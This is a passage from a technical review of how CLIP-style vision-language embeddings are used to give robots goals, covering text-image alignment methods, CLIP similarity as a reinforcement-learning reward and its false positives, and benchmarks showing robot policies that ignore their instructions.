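GRIF and MDT learned their alignment on data from one robot or benchmark. *Robotic-CLIP* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) tried to adapt CLIP for many robot tasks at once, using about 309,000 videos with descriptions. About 221,000 of them show people handling objects, and the rest show robots.

From each video, training takes an earlier frame and a later one, with vectors v₁ and v₂, and compares both with the vector p of the description. A contrastive loss matches them as in CLIP. A further term concerns their order:

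max( ‖v₂ − p‖ − ‖v₁ − p‖ + ε, 0 )

The loss is zero only if the later frame is closer to the description than the earlier frame is, by at least the margin ε. So a picture of an open microwave should match "open the microwave" better than a picture of a closed one, though both show a microwave.

Nguyen and colleagues froze CLIP's encoders to preserve what they had already learned, and trained a separate network that turns the two frames into a vector. This vector replaces the action words before the text encoder processes the sentence, so the description's vector depends partly on the pictures it is supposed to match. A robot given only an instruction doesn't yet have a picture of the finished action, so it is unclear how much of the closer match would remain in practice.

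The evaluation included a simulated kitchen where policies learned five tasks from text goals. The policies used the design of LIV, a 2023 method that trains image and text encoders for robots with a CLIP-style contrastive loss and an objective for estimating progress towards a goal. Nguyen and colleagues replaced LIV's encoders with three frozen versions of CLIP.

| Encoder in the LIV policy | Success |
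|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1.3% (± 0.8) |
| Alpha-CLIP | 12.6% (± 4.5) |
| Robotic-CLIP | 13.3% (± 4.1) |

Ordinary CLIP failed almost completely, even though the policy was trained on text goals. Swapping images for text therefore can't explain the failure, but the result does count against using raw CLIP features for this kind of control.

The table also gives little evidence that action data caused the improvement. Alpha-CLIP, a version of CLIP that receives a mask marking the relevant object but has no training on actions, accounts for nearly all of it, and the remaining 0.7 points are well within the margin of error. Without the term for frame order, Robotic-CLIP averaged 12.0% over the five tasks, slightly below Alpha-CLIP. Marking the relevant object apparently helped more on these tasks than training on actions.

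Robotic-CLIP did better in a test where a real arm had to grasp a named object. It succeeded 53% of the time with single objects and 50% in clutter, compared with 44% and 41% for Alpha-CLIP. Finding a named object is closer than following a goal to what CLIP already does well.

### Adding time to the shared space

Many instructions need several steps, and the recordings may contain each step but never the whole sequence. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, try to solve this by changing what counts as a match. Their method, TRA, has an encoder φ for the current state, ψ for goal pictures and ξ for instructions, and minimises

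L = L_policy + L_NCE( φ(s_t), ψ(s_{t+k}) ) + L_NCE( ψ(g), ξ(ℓ) )

Here L_policy is the behavioural cloning loss with both kinds of goal, and L_NCE is a contrastive loss. The middle term aligns each state with the state k steps later, where k is random and averages about 20. The last term aligns instructions with goal images.

Suppose some recordings show a robot opening a drawer, and others show it moving a mushroom from an open drawer to the table. The open drawer ends the first kind of recording and starts the second, so the middle term makes its vector similar to that of the later goal, the mushroom on the table. When the robot faces a closed drawer and is given the later goal, it therefore gets a vector similar to "drawer open", which it has learned to reach. The encoders can't make the two vectors too similar, because the policy must still distinguish an open drawer from a finished task.

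Myers, Zheng and colleagues tested the same policy with text goals and with picture goals on the same 13 tasks, a comparison that GRIF lacked. They used a real arm and made five to ten attempts at each task. The table gives the success rate for each type of goal, averaged over the tasks.

| Policy | Text goals | Picture goals |
|---|---|---|
| TRA | 78% | 72% |
| TRA without the temporal term | 20% | 18% |
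| Octo, a general robot policy | 26% | 40% |
| Separate policies, one for each kind of goal | 31% | 28% |

With TRA, text goals worked at least as well as image goals, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Of these systems, TRA comes closest to making the two interchangeable. Results still varied by task. For "put the corn on the plate and then put the sushi in the pot", TRA succeeded in 70% of attempts with text and 30% with an image. With ten attempts each, this gap could also be chance, but an image of the finished scene doesn't show which object to move first.

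A policy can score about the same with text as with pictures and still be poor. Without the temporal term, the two scores were just as close, but both were low. This version still had the contrastive term for instructions and pictures, yet it did worse with text than a policy trained on text alone.

This result is only weak evidence against the original GRIF, although Myers, Zheng and colleagues label this version GRIF too. Its goal encoder takes only the goal picture, whereas the original also encodes the starting picture. Most of the 13 tasks also need several steps, and the data had 72,000 instructions for just over 50,000 recordings. When almost every recording has a label, the policy has less need to learn from image goals. The result does show that aligning instructions with goal pictures isn't always worth the effort.

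*Long-VLA* (2025) adds a similar contrastive term for image goals and language goals to a vision-language-action model built for long tasks.

### From goal pictures to actions

Much of the work from 2026 gives instructions directly to vision-language-action models instead of aligning language with goal pictures, so a sentence doesn't need to stand in for a picture. The remaining question is whether the parts of the model that produce movement keep the meaning of the instruction.

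*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) describes SALT, a method that trains the codes a robot model uses to represent movements so that a frozen language model can write out the instruction from them. The early experiments with CLIP showed that writing out a text is a stricter test than matching it.

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) keeps a contrastive loss but applies it to only part of the model's action features. The method splits the features into a shared part, which it aligns with the instruction, and a private part, which can keep details such as the gripper's exact path. This is sensible because aligning all the features would push the model to discard whatever the instruction doesn't mention. The loss also counts every instruction for the same task as a correct match, which removes the false mismatches in CLIP's training.

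Other designs align smaller pieces. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) matches each action with text describing the current phase of the task, such as reaching or grasping, and reports that using one target for the whole task transferred less well. *A³-VLA* (2026) pulls the image patches of the target object towards the instruction and pushes the other patches away. It stops doing this once the robot touches the object, because the arm may then hide it. *SCRIPT* (2026) matches CLIP text vectors with recordings of a simulated humanoid's body state rather than with images.

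*CLIP-RT* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in turning CLIP itself into a policy. It adds CLIP's vectors for the camera image and the instruction, and compares the sum with vectors for phrases such as "move the arm forward by 10cm". The robot carries out the most similar phrase. After pretraining on 18.1 million robot steps and fine-tuning on recordings of the test tasks, the model beat OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model seven times its size, by 24% on average in nine unfamiliar tasks. CLIP's method of ranking short texts can therefore control a robot well, but choosing from a fixed list requires only a correct ranking.

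A toy experiment shows why a space trained on behaviour can differ from one trained on captions. *CLIP-RL* (Gautam and Diddigi, 2025) uses a grid world where objects of the same colour are near each other. The instruction "go to the red cone" is as close in wording to "go to the blue cone" as to "go to the red box", but knowing the route to the red box is more helpful for reaching the red cone. The paper aligns instructions with the weights of the networks that carry them out, then uses the result to choose starting weights for a new task. This cut training time by about half. The experiment had only four training tasks and one test task, so it illustrates the idea but provides limited evidence for it.

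### The cost in labels and in breadth

All of these methods need robot recordings with text, which the original plan was meant to avoid, though the amount varies a great deal. Myers and colleagues trained GRIF with different numbers of labels and measured how often the right pair of pictures was among the five best matches, out of 256, for a new instruction. The rate was 86% with 7,000 labels, 81% with 5,000, 73% with 3,000 and 52% with 1,000, compared with 2% for guessing. A few thousand labels were therefore enough for good matching in one set of toy kitchens, but the test didn't measure control. When Hamm adapted CLIP to a simulator, matching improved but control did not.

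Some labels take almost no effort to produce. Kang, Kim and colleagues generated their movement phrases automatically, by taking the largest component of each recorded movement and filling in one of 899 templates. This works for "move the arm left" because the recording contains the movement as numbers, but for "put the red block in the drawer" a person or a model has to recognise the block and the drawer.

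Fine-tuning on robot data can also erode the breadth that CLIP learned from the web. GRIF's recordings show about 100 kinds of object in 24 settings, far fewer than CLIP's training images cover. Training on them can improve the vectors for mushrooms and metal pots while damaging those for things robots seldom handle. *RARA* (2026) describes the same problem in robot policies, where learning to represent new situations also changes how the policy represents old ones. It adds a loss that keeps the features of selected old recordings near their previous values.

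The other methods protect CLIP in simpler ways. Myers and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's encoders with a learning rate ten times lower than for the rest of GRIF, while Reuss and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues froze them. It is hard to tell from their results whether this preserves enough of CLIP's breadth for robot goals, because MDT was trained on the tasks it was tested on, and GRIF's most novel scene was a new combination of objects. A more informative test would give the robot a goal involving an object that is common on the web but absent from the robot data, and compare its success before and after CLIP's fine-tuning.

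## Similarity to the goal as a reward

The other way to specify a goal with CLIP is to use it as a reward function. If x is the camera image's vector and t is the goal sentence's vector, both of length 1, the simplest version of this reward is their cosine similarity:

r(x) = x · t

The program encodes the sentence once and scores each new image as the robot produces it. This method needs no goal photographs or labelled recordings, but the robot has to practise, often for millions of steps.

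The premise to test here is that higher scores mean states nearer the goal, not that text and image vectors are interchangeable.

### What the modality gap does to the reward

Under the decomposition in Sharma and Saxena's study, the reward splits into

x · t = x⊥ · t⊥ + β̄_img βₜ + rₓ βₜ

Here βₜ is the sentence's coordinate along the gap direction, β̄_img is the average coordinate of images, and rₓ is this image's deviation from that average. The sentence stays the same throughout training, so β̄_img βₜ adds the same constant to every reward. If all episodes have the same length, it adds the same total to each and can't change which policy is best.

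The constant does matter if an episode ends as soon as the robot reaches the goal. Suppose every image scores 0.25 until the block is in the drawer and 0.30 once it is, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A robot that finishes at step 20 collects a total reward of about 5, while one that never finishes collects 25. A designer can avoid this by fixing the episode length, or by rewarding increases in the score instead of the score itself.

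The term rₓ βₜ doesn't cancel, because rₓ changes from image to image. With βₜ at −0.6, as in the toy case, an image whose coordinate is 0.05 below average gets 0.03 more reward, regardless of where the block is. The gap can add errors of this kind, but it doesn't necessarily spoil the reward by itself.

### Comparing the goal with other texts

A more serious problem is that the best-scoring image may not show the goal. In an invented example, the front of an open drawer partly hides a red block lying inside it. When the block is beside the drawer, both objects are in full view and the image scores 0.31 against "a red block in a drawer". When the block is inside, only a corner of it is visible and the image scores 0.28. When the block is across the table, the image scores 0.22. A robot trained on this reward would learn to bring the block to the drawer and leave it outside.

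Two designs from 2023 try to improve the reward by comparing the image with more than one text. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, add a baseline text that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". If b is the baseline's vector and L is the line through b and t, the reward is

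r(x) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj_L(x) + (1 − α) · x − t ‖²

where proj_L(x) is the point on L nearest to x. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine. At α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts, and some algebra shows that the reward then depends only on x · t − x · b. It rises with this difference as long as the difference is below 1 − t · b.

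At α = 1, anything that raises an image's similarity to both texts equally therefore has no effect on the reward. Most of the error from the gap cancels this way, shrinking from rₓ βₜ to rₓ (βₜ − β_b). But the line between the two text embeddings may not capture everything relevant to the goal, so Rocamonde and colleagues tune α.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, instead compare the goal with a list of other goals t₁, t₂ and so on that are possible in the same environment. A softmax over the list, which includes the goal itself, gives

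p(x) = exp(x · t/τ) / Σⱼ exp(x · tⱼ/τ)

The reward is 1 if p(x) exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first reward of 1. Computing p(x) is close to CLIP's own training task. It cancels anything an image adds equally to its similarity with every text, but not a sentence's higher similarity with all images, which can come from the sentence's coordinate along the gap direction.

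The table continues the invented example, with "a red block beside a drawer" as the second text and a temperature of 0.01.

| Position of the block | Similarity to "in" text | Similarity to "beside" text | Difference | Softmax probability of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the drawer | 0.31 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 12% |
| Inside, half hidden | 0.28 | 0.27 | +0.01 | 73% |

Both designs now score the block inside the drawer higher, and a threshold of 50% would reward only that state. But these numbers hold only if CLIP can distinguish "in" from "beside". If each image were equally similar to both texts, the differences would be zero and the probabilities 50% in both rows, so neither design would help. CLIP's near-chance results on left and right suggest that this could easily happen with spatial goals.

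### Tasks that CLIP rewards have taught

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each specified by one sentence. For these poses, they used the plain cosine similarity as the reward, without the baseline text. For each pose, they took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs and showed 100 of its attempts to a human rater. An attempt counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

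| Pose | Success |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

These are impressive results for a reward that took one sentence to write, though the only rater was one of the paper's authors. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. They attribute the other two weak results to CLIP, because a humanoid with its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing. The poses that worked change the whole outline of the body.

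The kneeling task also shows how much the reward depends on the encoder and on the look of the simulator. The largest publicly available CLIP model (ViT-bigG-14) gave 100% success and three smaller ones gave 0%, with two training runs per encoder. With the simulator's original colours and camera, success was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%.

Rocamonde and colleagues also scored the rewards without training a policy, using images that a person had labelled as kneeling or not. For such tasks, they measure √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels, so lower is better. This score improved smoothly with model size and didn't show at what size success would jump from 0% to 100%. A designer therefore can't easily tell from labelled images whether a reward is good enough to learn from.

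The evidence for the baseline text is weaker. It improved the correlation with the labels for kneeling, particularly with small models. It also helped in MountainCar, a simple test where a car has to climb a hill. With the plain drawing of the hill, the reward was poorly shaped and no agent learned the task. With a realistic mountain texture and the baseline text, the reward rose along the slope, and agents succeeded every time at most values of α.

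Baumli and colleagues used the softmax reward in a simulated house, where an agent had to find objects, lift them or place them near one another. They also used it on an emulated Android phone, where the agent had to open a named app. One policy learned many goals in each family of tasks, and the researchers used the true reward only to evaluate the policy. The true reward rose with the CLIP reward during training but stayed lower. Increasing the size of the CLIP model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate and improved the agents' performance.

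On the phone, wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", as one would expect, since CLIP was trained on captions. A robot's reward should likewise use "a red block in a drawer" instead of "put the red block in the drawer".

### Goals that depend on position

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) tested the plain cosine as a reward in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*. It worked for balancing a double pendulum, where it did slightly better than a reward computed from the true state. It failed at all three manipulation tasks they tried: pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one.

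In a series of images from the pushing task, a blue object moved towards a yellow one. The similarity to "yellow object close to a blue object" rose for most of the way but dropped at the closest position. A robot trained on this score would score highest by stopping just short of the goal, like the robot in the invented example.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues avoided this problem by using CLIP to find objects and rules to judge their positions. They collected images of random arm movements and located each object with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rules then turned the positions into captions, such as saying that one object is to the right of another if its horizontal coordinate is larger. They trained a CLIP-style model on these captions and gave a reward of 1 when the goal text scored higher than a set of wrong goal texts, and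 0 otherwise.

With this reward, the robot learned all three tasks about as well as it did with the true state. This suggests that the original score lacked the relation and that captions with reliable spatial information can supply it. However, a designer must know in advance which objects users will mention. Some relations also need an extra camera, since a front view can't show whether one object is behind another.

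### Text compared with photographs and drawings

A failure like this could come from CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder or the match between them. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate these causes by testing the same goals in four forms. A program searched recordings of a simulated kitchen for images showing a completed goal, such as an open microwave. The table shows how many of CLIP's 25 top-ranked images were correct, averaged over six tasks in the easiest setting.

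| Form of the goal | Correct images in the top 25 |
|---|---|
| Photographs of the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Photographs from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice | 11.4% |

Text did no better than chance. In three harder settings, it scored between 0% and 11%, while images of the same kitchen scored between 15% and 77%. The image encoder could evidently distinguish many of these goals, so most of the trouble seems to come from the text embeddings or how they match the images.

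The average modality gap probably isn't the cause. Cui and colleagues got their best results by comparing changes, which for a cosine means

cos( x − x₀, g − g₀ )

where x₀ is the robot's first image, and g₀ and g describe the starting state and the goal. Each subtraction involves two vectors of the same modality, so the average offset between modalities cancels. For text goals, they found it best to compare the changes by distance, but the offset cancels there too. A more likely explanation is that the change from "closed" to "open" has one direction in text vectors and another in image vectors, as Koishigarina and colleagues found for colours.

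CLIP's advantage with image goals was also limited to the simulated kitchen. On real videos of people opening things, with frames from other videos as goals, CLIP's top choices were correct 47% of the time, compared with about 90% for two encoders trained without captions. So a designer who has goal photographs may do better with an encoder whose embedding space isn't shared with text.

Cui and colleagues also trained a policy from existing recordings, using similarity to the goal as the reward. It reached 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for behavioural cloning. The goals were internet photographs, though, so this result isn't evidence that rewards based on text would work.

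### Why learning finds false positives

A reward can look accurate on a set of test images and still fail in training, because reinforcement learning doesn't sample images at random. Suppose, in another invented example, that the scores of failed states follow a bell curve around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a success scores 0.30. A randomly chosen failure then outscores a success only 0.6% of the time, so a test on random pairs would put the reward's accuracy at 99.4%. But a robot that tries 10,000 sufficiently different failed states will find about 60 that outscore a success.

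Training leads the robot to return to those states and try variations on them, some of which may score even higher. The more thoroughly the robot explores, the more of these errors it can find.

A false negative is a low reward for a state that meets the goal. Unlike a false positive, it does not teach the robot to seek out the wrong state. The robot misses a chance to learn but may later succeed in a state that CLIP scores correctly. False negatives can still prevent learning if they occur for nearly every success, as with the block hidden in the drawer.

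Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, make this asymmetry more precise by treating the similarity reward as an estimate h(s) of how much true reward the agent can still earn from state s. They build on an earlier result that splits a policy's shortfall from the best policy into two parts, one from incomplete learning and one from errors in h. If h never overestimates, the part from its errors has a fixed upper bound. A single overestimate can break the condition behind that bound, so false positives can remove the guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that every false positive slows learning.

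### Experiments on false positives

Huang and colleagues tested similarity rewards in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with ladders, skulls and keys; Minigrid, where the agent has to visit objects in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent followed a list of instructions and received similarity rewards in addition to the game's own rare rewards. Images from these games look nothing like photographs, so the researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play with matching instructions.

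They then checked the scores on pairs they had deliberately altered by playing the recording backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or cutting one step from either the recording or the instruction. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the fine-tuning had included similar pairs as examples of wrong matches. Not every high score is a clear failure, since a recording of two steps does satisfy an instruction for the first. High scores on the backward and negated pairs are more serious, because a robot that closes a drawer could get the reward for opening it.

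In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected rewards over large areas of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. The table shows the effect on learning. Each score is a kind of average of the success rates on a game's subtasks. The exploration bonus rewards the agent for seeing new things, and the similarity reward in the table scores single frames.

| Rewards in addition to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
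|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected similarity and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents with the similarity reward did worse than agents with no extra reward. False positives may not be the only reason. In Crafter, the fixed instructions were also a handicap, because they didn't cover events such as a zombie attack. Still, the Crafter result shows that a good test score doesn't guarantee a useful reward, since about 98% of the rewards the fine-tuned model gave on Crafter test recordings were correct.

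Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with an artificial reward based on the game's internal state so they could test the two kinds of error separately. One version left out a percentage of the correct rewards. The other gave all the correct rewards but added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong locations across a percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. This supports the argument about asymmetry, but the two percentages are hard to compare because a map has far more wrong locations than goals.

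The correction in the table, called BiMI, makes the reward stricter:

r = max( 1[score ≥ q] − p(ℓ), 0 )

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity score reaches a threshold q and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set q using a sample of correct pairs so that most of them pass. The agent can earn this reward only once per instruction. The number p(ℓ) is how often instruction ℓ passed the threshold in the previous round of training. The agent therefore earns little for an instruction that seems to succeed all the time.

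BiMI tripled the similarity reward's score in Minigrid. But the exploration bonus alone reached 55.5 there, and adding the corrected similarity raised that by only 2.2 points. In Crafter, the combination did much worse than the bonus alone. Adding the corrected similarity clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267.

These results fit those of Baumli and colleagues, who saw no case of the CLIP reward rising while the true reward fell. Their reward was also all-or-nothing and ended the episode, so an agent couldn't keep collecting reward from one false positive. They add that their finding held within their training budget, and longer training might have revealed more errors. Rocamonde and colleagues recommend independent monitoring of any agent trained this way and leave the effect of stronger optimisation to future work.

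### Rewards in 2026

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, still use CLIP scores, but add a penalty for looking like the start of the episode:

Φ(x) = 0.7 · (x · t) − 0.3 · (x · x₀)

where x₀ is the vector of the first image. They tested the score on six recordings of successful robot tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Each recording supplied four images, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, so there were 18 steps from one image to the next. The score rose in 13 of them. Coin flips would do that well about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence that the score tracks progress. It rose at every step in only two of the six recordings, and did worst with small objects such as the peg.

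The score also rose from the first image to the last in all six recordings, but the penalty makes that easy. The first image has a similarity of 1 with itself, so any change to the scene reduces the penalty. A fall in similarity to the first image from 1 to 0.85 adds 0.045 to Φ, while a rise of 0.03 in similarity to the goal text adds only 0.021. The robot could increase its score more by knocking things over than by approaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues did not include the penalty alone in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the goal text contributes.

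Reward-Zero's completion bonus shows a case in which the gap doesn't cancel. The bonus is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp( −k (Φ − c) ))

with default values of k = 10 and c = 0.7. If the image has a cosine of 0.3 with the goal text, which is normal for a matching pair, and 0.9 with the first image, Φ is −0.06. The bonus is then about 0.05% of its maximum. Unless a designer rescales Φ or lowers c, the bonus will hardly ever switch on. Any design that compares a raw image-text cosine with a fixed number has to allow for the gap in this way.

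Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, adding Reward-Zero to a hand-designed reward. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-designed reward alone. This suggests that a CLIP score can be a useful addition, but the hand-designed reward already specified the goal.

Generative vision-language models, which read images and produce text, offer another way to judge success. They don't have to compress the scene and the goal into two vectors before comparing them, so in principle they can avoid some of CLIP's problems with relations. SuccessVQA, an early example from 2023, is a version of Flamingo fine-tuned to answer whether an agent has completed its task. According to Rocamonde and colleagues, its developers did not train reinforcement learning policies with it, so it is unclear how reliable it would be if an agent learned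 to exploit its errors.

Zhang and colleagues compared their CLIP score with a generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model described each image, and a separate text encoder measured how similar the description was to the goal sentence. With the two best prompts, this score rose in 12 of the 18 steps, compared with 13 for CLIP. A difference of one step is too small to determine which method is better.

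The generative model made different errors from CLIP. It sometimes described progress that hadn't happened, such as a peg "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. Goals phrased as commands made this worse, because the model repeated the goal's wording before the robot had done anything. When the prompt asked only for visibly completed actions, the model described every image as showing none, and the score never rose.

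This was a hard test for the generative model, which has only 3 billion parameters. The test also converted the model's description back into a vector, so it still relied on cosine similarity. Asking the model whether the peg is in the hole would use it more directly, but the test didn't include that.

Speed is a practical reason to keep using CLIP. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image and the generative model about 2 seconds. Scoring 2 million images one at a time would take CLIP under three hours and the generative model 46 days.

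## Whether a policy follows the goal it is given

A robot that closes a drawer on request may be following the request, or it may close the drawer whenever it sees one. Success rates don't show which is true if the request always matches what the robot usually does in that scene. This leaves doubt about whether the policy followed the text goal in many reported results, including Hamm's.

### Encoding failures, ignored goals and control failures

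Suppose a user asks a robot to put the blue block in the drawer, and the block doesn't end up there. In an encoding failure, the goal vector doesn't distinguish the blue block from the red one. If the policy ignores its goal, the vector may encode the colour, but π(a | s, g) is nearly the same for every goal g. In a control failure, the robot reaches for the blue block but drops it.

A formula from Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, helps to explain why a policy would learn to ignore its goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a, given camera image o and instruction ℓ, is

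P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)

P(a | o) describes what the robot usually does in a given scene, and P(ℓ | a, o) describes how well the action fits the instruction. If every training recording at a table shows the same task, P(a | o) is enough to predict the actions, and training does little to make the policy use the instruction.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) gives an upper limit on the success rate of a policy that ignores language. If a scene allows k tasks and each attempt can complete only one of them, the policy succeeds at most 1/k of the time on average. The instruction does not change the probability of each behaviour, so the policy's success rates on the k tasks add up to at most 100%. The limit is 10% with ten tasks per scene and 100% with one, where ignoring the instruction does not lower the success rate a policy can reach.

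### Four tests, and what they would show

The most direct test is to keep the scene the same and change the instruction to another task that is possible there. It works best if researchers record which object the gripper reaches for, as well as whether the robot completes the task.

A second test is to keep the instruction the same and move the objects. A policy that has memorised a location will go there even if the named object is no longer there.

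Researchers can also test the policy with an empty instruction. If success stays high, the benchmark doesn't require language. A drop is harder to interpret, because an empty instruction is unfamiliar input, and that alone may cause the policy to fail.

Finally, researchers can give the same goal in another form, such as a photograph of the outcome. If the policy succeeds with the photograph but fails with the sentence, it can do the task, and the problem is in how it receives the sentence.

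The invented results below are for three policies at a table with a red block, a blue block and a drawer. The usual task is to put the red block in the drawer.

| Goal and scene | What counts | Encoding failure | Ignored goal | Control failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red block in the drawer" | Finishes the task | 45% | 90% | 30% |
| "Red block in the drawer" | Reaches for the red block | 50% | 95% | 95% |
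| Same sentence, blocks swapped | Reaches for the red block | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| "Blue block in the drawer" | Reaches for the blue block | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Photograph of the blue block in the drawer | Reaches for the blue block | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| No goal | Reaches for the red block | 50% | 95% | 50% |

The policy that ignores its goal does best on the usual test. It always goes to where the red block normally is, so it fails when the blocks or the instruction change. The policy with the encoding failure gets the same vector for both sentences, so it picks a block at random, but it does well when the goal is a photograph. The policy with the control failure chooses the right block but rarely completes the task.

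Real policies can have all three problems at once. The photograph test also can't show whether the sentence vector lacks the colour or encodes it in a form the policy can't use. A probe on the sentence vector would help settle that.

Rewording the instruction is a common test too, but it measures something else. A policy that ignores language will pass it perfectly.

### How vision-language-action models read an instruction

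Most recent robot policies that take instructions are vision-language-action models. Many of them still use an image encoder from the CLIP or SigLIP family, but not in the same way as the single-vector designs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these models. OpenVLA, for example, joins the features of SigLIP and DINOv2, and a small network passes them to Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model reads the instruction as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs further tokens that stand for movements.

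π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, builds on PaliGemma, which combines a SigLIP image encoder with a language model. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movements. PaliGemma keeps the image as a long list of patch features instead of pooling it into one vector. At a resolution of 448 by 448 pixels there are 1,024 of them, according to Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*. Not every model uses this family of encoders. NORA, for example, starts from Qwen2.5-VL.

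These designs don't need the second premise of the interchangeability claim, because no text vector has to match an image vector. Earlier work cited by Shanbhag and colleagues found that image features enter the language model nearly at right angles to its text embeddings. This is a kind of modality gap, but the later layers are trained on both kinds of input and can learn to relate them. Patch features also keep more information about where things are than a pooled vector does. The fourth premise still applies in a changed form, because the policy still has to act on the goal it is given.

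CLIP-RT is an exception that keeps single vectors. Kang and colleagues built it on an open CLIP model with 986 million parameters, and it adds the image vector f(v) to the instruction vector h(ℓ). The score of a movement phrase u is then proportional to

f(v) · h(u) + h(ℓ) · h(u)

The image and the instruction each contribute separately, which limits what the policy can do. Let d(v) be how much the image favours "left" over "right", and e(ℓ) how much the instruction does. Suppose the red block is on the left in layout 1 and on the right in layout 2, with the blue block on the other side. Choosing correctly requires

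d₁ + e_red > 0 and d₂ + e_blue > 0

d₁ + e_blue < 0 and d₂ + e_red < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line makes d₁ + d₂ + e_red + e_blue positive, and adding the two in the second makes the same sum negative, so no amount of training can satisfy all four. The robot might compensate with other movements, but it can't rank left and right correctly in every case. An adapted version of CLIP-RT succeeded in about 93% of attempts on LIBERO, but LIBERO usually assigns one task to each layout, so this result doesn't contradict the argument.

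### Success without instructions

LIBERO's simulated tasks have become the standard test for these models. Its four commonly used suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. Fang and colleagues ran three models with and without the instruction.

| Model | All suites, with instruction | All suites, blank | Object suite, blank | Goal suite, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
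| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, picks up the right grocery item in the Object suite almost every time without being told which one the user wants. The Goal suite uses the same scene for all ten tasks, so a policy without language can succeed at most about 10% of the time, and two of the three models scored almost exactly that. With the instruction, all three scored above 95% on this suite, so they can use language when nothing else identifies the task.

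Fei and colleagues also blanked the instruction for OpenVLA-OFT but report a marked drop only on the Long suite. This conflicts with the table. Fang and colleagues' result for the Goal suite is easier to believe because of the ceiling.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's correction, π0 succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on the Object suite and 5.4% on the Goal suite. Nobody can work out the task from "do something", so a high score on this test is better evidence that the benchmark can be solved without a specific instruction than that the policy understands language.

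### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Two benchmarks from October 2025 made the problem widely known. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variations of LIBERO tasks, which change the camera, the robot's starting position, the layout of the objects, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate by 25.3 percentage points on average across ten models, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5% with new wording and to 37.2% with a new starting position.

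Fei and colleagues then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate dropped nearly to zero, and the robots usually picked up the original object. The models therefore tolerated new wording at least partly because the words had little effect on their actions.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests policies after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 had scored above 90% on the original tasks, but their scores fell sharply when the positions or tasks changed. π0.5 did best, with 38% on the Goal suite after the objects were moved, where the other two scored zero. In one example, a robot followed almost the same path after its instruction was replaced with "fdsgfdsgsd". In another, it closed its gripper on the empty spot where a bottle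 had been.

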